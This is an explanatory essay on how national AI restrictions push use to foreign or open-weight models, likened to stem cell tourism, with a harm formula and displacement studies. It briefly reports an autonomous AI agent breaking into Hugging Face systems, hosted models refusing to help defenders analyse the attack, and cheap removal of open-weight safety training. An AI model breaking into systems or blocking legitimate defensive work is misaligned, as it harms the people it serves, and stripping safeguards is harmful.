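# How national restrictions on AI capabilities move use to more permissive countries

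## What AI capability restrictions are and how use crosses borders

An AI capability restriction is a rule, or a company's own decision, that limits what an AI system can do, who may use it or who may build it. Governments and developers adopt such restrictions to prevent harms such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Some of the restricted use stops, and some continues with a foreign provider or in a permissive jurisdiction, meaning a country or state that allows, or does not police, what another one restricts. This continued use elsewhere is called displacement, and if it is large, a restriction that looks successful at home may have achieved little. AI controls are only a few years old, but medicine has a much longer record of displacement, because regulators have spent decades trying to stop clinics from selling unproven stem cell treatments.

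In September 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Celltex Therapeutics, a company in Houston, Texas, that the stem cells it grew for its patients were an unlicensed drug. According to Scientific American's *Controversial Stem Cell Company Moves Treatment out of U.S.* (2013), Celltex stopped injecting patients in the United States and told customers in January 2013 that it expected to offer the treatment through doctors in Mexico. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. Rival foreign models stayed available, and one day after the shutdown the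 Beijing company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, which anyone may download. However, Shen (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that American models kept a significant lead.

### Four kinds of restriction

The June 2026 order restricted access to a hosted model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet without having a copy of it. The provider can therefore monitor requests, refuse them, close accounts, block a country or withdraw the model. A restriction need not shut a model down. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI, another American developer, had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Companies also restrict access on their own initiative. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, and offered the public Fable 5, which is the same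 underlying model with heavier safeguards. Those safeguards include classifiers, small AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones.

A restriction on release keeps a developer from publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that a computer needs to run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify limits on open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor and act. Where no law applies, developers decide for themselves whether to release weights. Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping their most capable models closed, while Nvidia, Meta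 and the model-sharing company Hugging Face favour openness.

Most of the world's AI prohibitions forbid particular uses rather than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer. Their prohibitions address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A ban on conduct doesn't change what the model can do. It applies to the user or the business that deploys the model, so the authorities usually act only after someone has broken the rule. Only 22 percent of all the provisions in the catalogue are in binding law.

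Restrictions on chips and computing act earlier, by limiting who can build or run large models. They usually take the form of export controls, laws that require government permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. These controls are attractive because the hardware is concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 estimates that the United States holds about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15 percent. Yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 while under severe American chip restrictions. The model had open weights and, by the company's account, rivalled leading closed systems in performance.

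A restriction's legal form does not determine what kind of restriction it is. The June 2026 order was legally an export control, although it concerned access to a service rather than the transfer of chips. When withdrawing the order, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that the company needed no licence for exports, "including deemed export or deemed reexport" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which American law treats as though the technology had left the country. That is why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

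### What a provider can take back

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places hosted and open-weight models on a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download, and finally to weights, code and training data with no conditions on their use. The step to downloadable weights is the important one for forecasting displacement, because a developer cannot recall published weights or make anyone install an improved version, whereas the host of a closed model can send a correction to every user at once. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which deters many casual users, but a determined user can still find a copy that somebody else kept.

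Safeguards are also easy to remove from models with published weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Meta model for under $200 of computing. Gomes objects that closed models share this weakness, since other researchers degraded the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own customisation service. That is true, but OpenAI can close or police that service, and no company can do the same for weights that others have already downloaded.

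A restriction on a hosted model can therefore take full effect in an evening and still fail if users can switch to a substitute, meaning another model or service good enough for the task the restriction was meant to prevent. The substitute's ability at that task matters more than its general ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. Anthropic, which was contesting the June order, found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could spot the same software flaws that had prompted the order.

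### What a country's law can reach

A government can punish people and firms on its own territory and put pressure on foreign firms that want to do business there, but it has much less power beyond that. For example, the CCTRN, an American research network for cell therapy, warns patients that the FDA does not regulate stem cell treatments used solely in other countries and typically has little information about them.

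Legislators have tried to extend their rules beyond their borders. The EU's AI Act applies to providers in other countries when they intend their systems' output to be used in the Union, and its preamble gives preventing circumvention as a reason. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that this leaves a gap, because if a human makes a decision between the AI system and the European recipient, it is arguable whether the result is still an AI output. Scholars disagree about whether European rules change what people elsewhere receive, and Schwab and colleagues set out both positions. On one view, the rules have only local effects because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and because a separate version for each market would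 be expensive, they become the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed the code.

The American order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and it worked because the company carrying it out was American. It gave the US government no power over GLM-5.2. Most governments have even less power, because the most capable models come from the United States and China, and other countries must regulate developers that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they "cannot license or tax". These governments can often regulate an intermediary instead, meaning a business that stands between provider and user, such as a reseller, payment processor, app store, advertiser or cloud company.

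### Users, providers and inputs

Users move most easily, and they may intend no harm. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that they finished the work with GLM 5.2 on their own computers. The hosted models' safeguards moved a defender to a Chinese model without anyone crossing a border. Hugging Face still recommended keeping those safeguards and having a vetted self-hosted model in reserve.

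Providers can also relocate, shifting their business, staff or equipment to another jurisdiction, whether or not their old customers follow. Clinics have done this repeatedly. The Institute for Cellular Medicine, for example, set up in Panama in 2013 after operating in India, Mexico and Costa Rica, according to Solis, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama*. Warnings that AI developers will move are more common than evidence that they do. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", choosing a location for its lighter rules, will draw development to places with minimal oversight. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), an opinion article by Tshilidzi Marwala, makes a similar prediction but gives no data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the premise and calls the supposed lawlessness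 of Chinese AI development largely a myth. Without a count of actual departures, such warnings deserve little weight, because a company that would save money under lighter rules has an obvious reason to say it might leave.

Inputs are what a provider needs to operate, which for AI means mainly chips, computing time, weights and skilled staff. They can cross a border while users and providers stay where they are. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. Renting computing power from a data centre abroad achieves a similar result without shipping anything. Stem cell businesses also move inputs. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2012) to Celltex describes frozen vials of cells that came from Seoul and Maryland, without records, for use in manufacturing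 in Texas.

### Unproven therapies, their sellers and their patients

An unproven therapy is a treatment sold to patients without adequate evidence from controlled trials that it is safe and effective. For cell products, *Regulated, reliable, and reputable* defines the term more exactly, as products marketed directly to patients that the FDA would regulate as biological products, or whose composition, safety or efficacy nobody has evaluated for the condition in question. The term does not apply to all stem cell treatments, since transplants of blood-forming cells are an accepted treatment for blood diseases.

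The sellers are mostly private clinics that advertise online. *Unproven stem cell interventions* (Master, Matthews and Abou-el-Enein, 2021) cites a rough estimate, based on the clinics' own advertising, of 60,000 patients and $2.4 billion a year worldwide. Many clinics are tiny, and in the United States nearly 70 percent have one to three practitioners. Solis and colleagues searched the web in October 2025 and found six such businesses in Panama, which charged $5,000 to $50,000 for treatments for conditions including spinal cord injury, autism and infertility. All six sold travel packages that combined treatment with extras such as flights, accommodation and local tours.

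Patients travel for unproven stem cell treatments because ordinary medicine cannot cure their illness and they have no place in a trial. *Managing the potential and pitfalls during clinical translation* explains that most stem cell trials are small, early safety tests with strict entry rules, so many patients feel they are being denied treatment. Clinics selling unproven treatments offer them certainty, with polished websites and moving testimonials. Some patients do not have to go far. *Unproven stem cell-based interventions & physicians’ professional obligations* notes that the trade, which people associate with China, India and Mexico, has grown in countries with well-established controls, including the United States. Strict rules may also go unenforced. Panama has required ethical review of every stem cell study since 2013 and adopted stricter rules in 2018, but Solis and colleagues,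 most of whom sit on its national research ethics committee, report that the health ministry had not addressed the committee's six notifications about irregular advertising.

### Where the comparison holds

Demand continues after a ban in both fields. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, which Gomes cites, 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. The figure includes suspected use, but it fits the long experience of clinics, where people who badly want something look for another supplier before they give it up.

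Rules for AI vary between countries as much as rules for cell therapies do. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, only the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Some governments also have a reason to keep the rules uneven. Master and colleagues observe that countries have loosened standards for cell therapies, or considered it, for economic advantage, and much national AI policy likewise gives priority to securing a share of AI's benefits.

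Providers in both fields have money at stake, and this affects how they act. Proposals to legalise the sale of unproven cell treatments or weaken their review came up in Panama in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Some of the clinics were behind these efforts, but the government adopted none of the proposals. In AI, a restriction on one company can benefit another. Zhipu's shares rallied after the June shutdown, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Shen that the market had "immediately understood the opening" for the company.

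### Where the comparison fails

The flight and a bill of up to $50,000 keep many patients, even desperate ones, from going to a foreign clinic, while a user can often switch to a foreign AI service in minutes. The history of clinics therefore probably understates how much AI use will move when a good substitute exists, and how fast. Regulators can also act faster against AI, as long as the model is hosted. Master and colleagues note that American cases against stem cell clinics can take years to go from inspections and warning letters to the courts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received its order at 5:21 in the afternoon, and it announced the shutdown the same day.

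Cells are harder to reproduce than model weights. Celltex had to grow each batch in a laboratory, and FDA inspectors found numerous batches that failed sterility checks during production. A clinic that moves needs a new laboratory with trained staff, and it treats fewer people in the meantime. A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original and costs almost nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse a release. Smaller models run on consumer hardware, but the largest still need equipment that much of the world lacks. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries hosted public cloud centres with the necessary chips.

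AI misuse also differs from stem cell tourism in who is harmed. The patient bears most of the physical and financial risk of a bad treatment, as the International Society for Stem Cell Research warns in *Unproven Stem Cell “Treatments”*. *Multiorgan failure with fatal outcome after stem cell tourism* reports on one patient who died. Stem cell tourism has wider effects, such as lost trust in regulators, but it puts the home country's other residents in little physical danger. Misuse of AI often hurts third parties who never chose the risk. Someone anywhere can use a foreign model to break into a hospital's computers in any country, including the one that imposed the restriction. Moving that user to a foreign provider protects nobody, and it may deprive the authorities of records that a domestic provider would have kept.

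Anyone judging a restriction should first measure how far use and harm fell at home and how far they rose elsewhere. They should then identify who can move, because a ban that hobbyists cannot avoid may barely affect a company with foreign offices. Next, past enforcement against clinics gives some idea of which measures held and for how long. It is worth forecasting what a proposed AI restriction would do and choosing among the alternatives only after these steps. Monitoring must continue after the choice, because a new open-weight release can supply a substitute that did not exist when the forecast was made.

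## How to tell whether a restriction reduced harm or moved it

Whether a restriction that moves some use also reduces harm depends on the displacement rate and the harm ratio. The displacement rate is the increase in use elsewhere that the restriction causes, divided by the decrease at home. If a ban stops 100 treatments at home and causes 40 more abroad, the displacement rate is 0.4. The harm ratio is the harm per use in the new place divided by the harm per use in the old one, so a ratio of 2 means that each use does twice as much harm after it moves.

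### The test

Suppose a restriction stops D uses at home, each of which did an average amount of harm, h. The restriction avoids D × h of harm. If the displacement rate is d, then d × D additional uses appear elsewhere, and if the harm ratio is r, each of them does r × h of harm. The harm that appears elsewhere is therefore d × D × r × h. Subtracting the harm avoided at home gives:

change in total harm = D × h × (d × r − 1)

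A restriction reduces total harm only if the displacement rate multiplied by the harm ratio is below 1. The displacement rate is the number of uses that appear elsewhere for each use that stops, and the harm ratio is how harmful a use is in the new place relative to the old one. The restriction breaks even when the displacement rate equals 1 divided by the harm ratio. If the new place is five times as dangerous as the old one, harm rises once the displacement rate passes 0.2. If the new place is no more dangerous, harm can rise only when the displacement rate is above 1.

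In an invented example, clinics in one country sell 1,000 unproven treatments a year, and 1 percent cause a serious infection, or 10 in total. A ban stops 800 treatments and so avoids 8 infections at home. But 200 of those 800 patients travel to foreign clinics where the infection rate is 3 percent, and 6 of them are infected. The ban has prevented 2 infections overall. If 300 travel, 9 are infected and the ban has added 1 infection.

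| Patients who travel | Displacement rate | Displacement rate × harm ratio of 3 | Infections at home | Infections abroad | Total (10 before the ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 267 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

In the last row, total harm has risen even though the ban has ended 80 percent of the domestic trade and 500 of the 800 patients who lost their treatment have given it up altogether.

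The harm ratio is usually harder to measure than the displacement rate. Patients who travel may be sicker than those who stay at home, so a higher infection rate abroad may partly reflect the patients rather than the clinics. The evaluator should compare similar patients in both places, or at least say which way the difference probably biases the result. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as harm. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a US Justice Department guide for police, calls displacement benign when the crime that moves does less harm than before, and malign when it makes matters worse. He suggests that even complete displacement could be worthwhile if it moved crime away from children or the elderly, but warns that such a policy raises ethical problems.

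### What AI adds to the calculation

A government that bans a therapy can reasonably count only infections among its own residents, but AI misuse often hurts third parties, so the total should include its victims regardless of where the user is. When an attacker switches to a foreign model, the harm ratio may be above 1 if the foreign provider doesn't monitor its users, or below 1 if the foreign model is worse at the task.

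A substitute may also gain users whom the restriction never affected. Publicity about a ban can introduce people to a foreign model, and the extra revenue can pay for a better or cheaper version that attracts still more. The displacement rate includes all of this use that the restriction caused, so it can exceed 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a restriction stops 800 harmful uses of a model, that 200 of them move to a foreign substitute, and that the substitute gains another 100 harmful uses from newcomers. The displacement rate is 300/800, or 0.375. A survey of only the original users would give a rate of 0.25.

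An overall displacement rate can be misleading when a small group of users does most of the damage. Imagine a hosted model with 990 harmless users and 10 attackers who each cause one serious incident. A restriction removes all of them, and 90 harmless users and all 10 attackers switch to a substitute, where the attackers cause the same 10 incidents. The restriction has removed none of the harm, even though the displacement rate is only 0.1. Incidents per user have risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, so the harm ratio is 10, and multiplying it by the displacement rate gives 1. Anyone who assumed a harm ratio of 1 would wrongly conclude that the restriction had removed 90 percent of the harm. In such cases, it is better to estimate the displacement rate for the small group alone.

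### Estimating what the restriction caused

The evaluator needs to estimate what would have happened without the restriction, because the fall in harm at home and the rise elsewhere count only if the restriction caused them. A simple before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed. Guerette's guide gives a hypothetical example in which crime falls from 200 to 100 incidents where police act and rises from 100 to 150 nearby. By this comparison, the displacement rate is 0.5 and the police prevented 50 crimes overall.

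If crime fell from 200 to 160 over the same period in a comparison area that the police action could not have affected, crime was evidently falling by a fifth anyway. Without the police action, the first area would have had 160 incidents, so the police prevented 60 there, not 100. The nearby area would have had 80 but had 150, so 70 moved in. The displacement rate is now about 1.17, and the action added 10 crimes in total, which reverses the earlier conclusion even though the counts from the first two areas are the same.

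Criminologists put this calculation into one number, the weighted displacement quotient. The formula appears in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*:

quotient = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the number of crimes in the area where police act, D the number in the area to which crime might move, and C the number in the comparison area, with b for before and a for after. In the example, the quotient is 0.4375 divided by −0.375, or about −1.17, which is the displacement rate with its sign reversed. According to the Center's guide to interpreting the coefficients, a result between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and a result below −1 means that it cancelled all of it. A positive result means that crime fell in the neighbouring area too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.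 The quotient gives all crimes equal weight, so an evaluator who finds a quotient of −0.5 and a harm ratio of 3 should conclude that total harm rose, since 0.5 × 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1.

The choice of places matters as much as the formula. Guerette advises picking a displacement area where there is some reason to expect crime to move, and keeping it small enough for the extra crimes to stand out. The comparison area must resemble the response area without being exposed to the police action. For AI, an unexposed comparison area is often hard to find. Anthropic took two models offline for every customer in June 2026, so no country could serve as the comparison. An evaluator would have to use another comparison, such as tasks for which people rarely used those models.

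When no single unrestricted place resembles the restricted one, researchers can construct a synthetic control, a weighted average of several unrestricted places. They choose the weights so that the average follows the restricted place as closely as possible before the restriction. If the average also shows what would have happened there without the restriction, any later gap between the two is an estimate of the restriction's effect.

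### The age-verification laws

One of the clearest applications of this method to an online restriction concerns pornography. Louisiana began requiring adult websites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023, and many other American states followed. Pornhub, the largest such site, verified ages in Louisiana but blocked visitors from nearly all of those other states. XVideos, a large competitor based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws. This resembles a national restriction on AI in which the main provider complies, a foreign one does not, and users can switch in seconds.

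Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the response with Google Trends, which reports how often people in each state search for a term relative to all searches there. They first compared Louisiana with a weighted combination of other states. They then publicly registered their hypotheses and used a related method to study more states. They compared searches in the three months after the laws took effect with an estimate of what searches would have been without the laws. Searches for Pornhub were 51 percent lower than the estimate, and searches for XVideos were 48.1 percent higher. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user's connection appear to come from another place, were 23.6 percent higher. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same figures.

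Pornhub's 51 percent fall and XVideos' 48 percent rise can't be compared directly, because Pornhub had about three times as many searches. If Pornhub began with 300 searches and XVideos with 100, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. The displacement rate is therefore about 0.31, and the two sites together lost about a quarter of their searches. Lang and colleagues likewise estimate that the net fall was about two-thirds of the fall at Pornhub alone. They add that the two sites make up only about 40 percent of the market, so the calculation leaves out use that moved to other sites.

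Searches are also only a proxy for use, because people can reach a site without searching for it. Still, Lang and colleagues found that searches and visits to the two sites moved closely together worldwide, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.81. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, instead measured the minutes people spent on the sites. They used browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones that the research company Comscore tracks with users' consent. They applied difference-in-differences, which compares the change on devices in states where Pornhub shut down with the change over the same weeks in states where it had not.

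Before the shutdowns, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 largest adult sites. About half of that time was on sites that never restricted access, so the laws did not directly affect it. Of the 2.39 minutes on sites that did restrict access, 1.41 continued on the same sites, 0.49 moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 0.49 was no longer spent on adult sites. Brown and colleagues attribute the 1.41 minutes to VPNs. They inferred this from the continued use, since the records do not show whether a VPN was on, and they acknowledge that some of it could be visits to the page announcing the block. Total time on the 25 sites fell by only about 10 percent.

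These figures give two displacement rates, depending on how one counts the VPN users.

| Measure | Decrease at restricted sites | Increase elsewhere | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues: searches, two sites, XVideos starting at 100 | 153 | 48 | 0.31 |
| Brown and colleagues: minutes, VPN use counted as staying on the restricted sites | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Brown and colleagues: minutes, VPN use counted as displaced | 2.39 | 1.90 | 0.8 |

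Either way of counting VPN use works if the harm ratio matches it. People who use a VPN to reach the same site see the same material as before, so their harm ratio is about 1. With either method, total harm falls only if a minute on a site that ignored the laws does less than twice the harm of a minute on a site that obeyed them. Brown and colleagues did not measure harm, so their figures cannot show whether this is true. The distinction between the two routes is more important for AI, because a person who reaches a blocked hosted model through a VPN or a reseller still meets the provider's safeguards, while a person who switches to an open-weight model may meet none.

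Neither study shows what children did, which was what legislators cared about most. Google Trends does not give users' ages, and the Comscore panel consists of adults. Brown and colleagues found indirect evidence, but it was mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 gave up less of their viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without. An AI restriction aimed at a small group of malicious users would be hard to evaluate for the same reason, because most of the available data will describe other users.

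### What criminologists found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, used 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for particular crimes to test critics' long-standing claim that such measures simply move crime elsewhere. One such measure was tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, after which robberies at the machines fell and bank robberies did not rise. According to Guerette's guide, the 102 evaluations contained 572 separate checks for displacement or spillover benefits. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and a spillover benefit in 27 percent. In 13 evaluations with enough data for a fuller calculation, displacement was on average smaller than the gain.

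Full displacement is therefore not the default. But a forecaster should not put the 26 percent into the formula as a displacement rate, because it is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, large or small. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and recommends using the numbers only as a general guide.

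Whether displacement was more common than spillover benefits depended on the type of displacement. In checks of neighbouring places, benefits were more common, at 37 percent against 23 percent for displacement. Displacement was more common in checks for whether offenders chose different targets, at 33 percent against 24 percent, and in checks for changes of method, at 22 percent against 12 percent. Replacing a restricted model with an unrestricted one is more like changing methods than moving to a new neighbourhood, so the figures for methods are probably the better guide, although they come from only 49 checks.

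Guerette attributes the limited displacement to the effort of moving. Offenders know certain places and techniques, and unfamiliar ones are riskier and take time to learn. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. After police cracked down on a street prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade and few moved to other areas. This reasoning applies less well to AI, since a new chat service works much like the old one and is no further away. It applies better to tasks that require users to learn to run a model on their own equipment.

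Other evidence goes against the reassuring view. In 2016 the city of Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) report in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* that the direct effects were modest and that crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to nearby streets. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 to 3 percent. However, homicides and rapes seem to have fallen by about 5 percent across the city. They interpret this as a sign that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion. Because the trial was large and randomized, it deserves more weight than any single small evaluation in the 2009 review.

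Guerette similarly distinguishes career criminals, who will learn new skills to continue, from opportunists, who often stop. If the same is true of AI misuse, a restriction will most affect people who would have misused a model only because it was easily available. A criminal group that earns its living from break-ins will look for a substitute, and its displacement rate could be close to 1 even when the average for all users is low.

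### Measurements that mislead

The most common mistake is to count closures, because enforcement agencies can see and report them. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines an international police operation against websites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Police seized 49 of the sites' web addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. More than half of the sites in the first group returned, typically within a day, and all of the second group returned within a median of two days. The returning sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before, but the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 percent after the first seizures and hardly at all after the second, and the effect lasted for at most about six weeks. Of these figures, only the attack counts measure harm. Counting closed clinics has the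 same weakness, since a clinic may reopen under another name or in another country.

Data that assign people to places by their internet address are unreliable when a restriction depends on location. Google Trends works this way, as Brown and colleagues point out. If a Texan searches for a blocked site through a VPN server in Oregon, the search counts as Oregon's. The fall in Texas looks larger than it is, and if Oregon is a comparison state, its figures include some of the displaced use. Relative figures can also mislead, because a foreign model's share of the tokens (the units of text that models process) on a marketplace can rise while its total use stays the same, if people use a blocked rival less.

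Missing data abroad make nearly every restriction look better. Guerette warns that offenders may move to jurisdictions from which police can't obtain figures, so studies undercount displacement. Patients who travel to foreign clinics also disappear from the records, and nobody logs what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. An evaluator who can't measure use abroad can still use the break-even rate. If the foreign service seems to be about three times as harmful, the restriction fails once a third of the lost use reappears there, and the evaluator can judge whether that much displacement is plausible. The evaluator may also be able to count victims instead of users. Vu and colleagues could do this because their records covered attacks worldwide, whichever site had sold them.

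Trends that began before the restriction can bias the estimate in either direction. If a cheap foreign model was already gaining users quickly, attributing all of its later growth to a ban would exaggerate displacement. If use at home was already falling, the ban would appear to have caused a decline that would have happened anyway. Researchers check for this by comparing the restricted and unrestricted places during the earlier period, when there should be no gap caused by the restriction. Brown and colleagues found that time spent on Pornhub differed by about 0.05 minutes per device per week between earlier weeks and the final month before the shutdown. After the shutdown, time spent fell by 0.76 minutes, so an earlier trend could account for very little of the change.

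The start date needs the same care. The Texas law was due to take effect in September 2023, but litigation delayed it and Pornhub did not block Texans until March 2024. An analyst who used the official date would have counted six months of ordinary access as time under the restriction. Lang and colleagues reran their analysis with many combinations of dates, methods and groups of states, producing 3,200 estimates. The few that contradicted their hypotheses all used the date a law passed instead of the date it took effect.

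How long an evaluation should run depends on who has to adapt to the restriction. The sites selling attacks returned within days, but an evaluation that ended after a month would have missed the recovery in attacks. In the age-verification case, a short study would have understated the reduction, because total time on adult sites fell by 0.21 minutes per device per week in the first month after the shutdowns and by 0.50 minutes in the second.

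## Where patients and clinics went when unproven therapies were restricted

An evaluator can count displaced use only after working out where it went. Several stem cell businesses moved openly, and journalists, regulators and scholars tracked them for years. Selling a stem cell treatment involves finding patients, taking payment, growing or buying cells, and injecting them, and a company can do these things in different countries. Most of the businesses that moved relocated only some of these activities.

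### Celltex

Celltex began partly as a response to patients already going abroad. In *Stem Cell Therapy*, an early 2018 article from Courthouse News Service, Celltex chairman David Eller recalls that Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, asked him to start the company because he was tired of Texans having to go to Japan or Germany for stem cell therapy. Perry also promised a state law that would make the treatment legal. The law came in 2011, and Texas became a permissive jurisdiction inside a country with strict federal rules.

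Federal law prevailed. In its warning letter, the FDA classified Celltex's cells as a drug because growing them in culture alters them too much to count as ordinary transplanted tissue, and because the company was using them for purposes the original tissue does not serve. Celltex did not have permission even to test them on people.

Before it turned to Mexico, Celltex offered its customers the prospect of an FDA-approved trial, which it said in October 2012 would start within two months. By January 2013, Scientific American reported, the start had slipped until after a March meeting with the agency. Mexico mattered more to the business than the trial. Eller later told Courthouse News Service that trials helped a firm's credibility but "we don't make any money off of clinical trials".

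The new location was Hospital Galenia, a small private hospital in Cancún. *Texas Stem Cell Law Opens Door for Controversial Treatments* (Azvolinsky) describes it as a base for several medical tourism companies and says that Celltex's customers are mostly American. Mexico's health regulator approved the treatments. A Houston doctor who gave the injections said that Celltex charged $7,000 for 200 million cells, according to *Stem-Cell Therapy Takes Off in Texas* (Cyranoski, February 2012). The same number of cells cost $13,000 in Cancún, not including flights and hotels.

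The injections that the FDA had stopped took place abroad, but Celltex kept nearly everything else in the United States. InnovationMap, a Houston business news site, reports that 80 American facilities remove fat for the company and that its Houston laboratory grows the cells for 30 to 35 days before they go to Cancún. The laboratory opened in 2013 and is registered with the FDA, and Celltex has a permit to export the cells. Customers paid $6,500 to have cells extracted and stored. In January 2018 the company invited 115 people to a Houston hotel ballroom for wine, shrimp and testimonials, and offered them a 20 percent rebate on storage.

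Celltex does not seem to have lost customers by moving. It had about 230 when the FDA arrived in 2012, after at most a year and a half of treatment in Texas, or roughly 150 a year. InnovationMap later put the total at close to 1,300. If six years separate the two counts, Celltex gained about 180 customers a year while it was sending them to Mexico, so for this one company displacement may have been almost complete. This estimate is weak. Both counts come from the company, and its chief scientific officer gave the people in the ballroom a much higher figure of more than 4,000 treated. The counts may also include customers who paid to store cells but never flew to Cancún, and Celltex might have grown much faster in Texas without the FDA's letter.

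The customers who did travel had money or assets to sell. One Houston father, whose insurance covered nothing, had spent more than $40,000 on three doses for his teenage son, plus a week in Cancún. He was paying with the $150,000 he got from selling a rental property.

### RNL Bio, the Korean company behind Celltex

Celltex licensed its method from RNL Bio, a company in Seoul. Clinical use of adult stem cells was illegal in South Korea, so from 2006 RNL sent patients to clinics in Japan and China for their injections. By early 2012 it had sent more than 10,000, according to Cyranoski. The company and a processing facility stayed in Korea. In its response to the FDA's inspectors, Celltex included some procedures and records that appeared to belong to RNL's Korean plant rather than the one in Texas.

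Japan then tightened its own rules, partly because of RNL. *Regulatory Brokerage and Regulatory Cascades* (Sleeboom-Faulkner, 2025) reports one account in which the deaths of RNL patients made a new law necessary. Japan's regenerative medicine society and drug regulator had complained that the country was becoming a "therapeutic haven" for predatory foreign firms. The law, passed in 2013, required every institution that offered regenerative medicine to register, but did not ban the clinics.

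In March 2018 a Japanese review board gave a clinic in Fukuoka conditional permission to offer an Alzheimer's treatment developed by Nature Cell, a Korean company that runs a research institute jointly with RNL's successor. The law gave both companies a legal route into Japan, although its supporters had used RNL's conduct to justify it. Meanwhile, the same method had reached Texas under licence and had spread to Mexico after the FDA's letter.

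### Regenerative Sciences

Some companies respond to restrictions by changing their product instead of moving abroad, and Regenerative Sciences of Colorado did both. It sold patients injections of their own bone marrow cells, grown in culture. The FDA ordered it to stop in 2010 and won an injunction in 2012. *The malignant niche* (Sipp, 2017) reports that the company then moved the cultured product to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. During the litigation it had also introduced a "same-day" version, which it kept selling in Colorado under an obscure exception in federal rules for cells that a clinic removes and returns to the same patient during one surgical procedure.

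Other American sellers adopted the same defence, and most never had to leave the country. This helps to explain why a 2016 survey found more than 350 of them in the United States.

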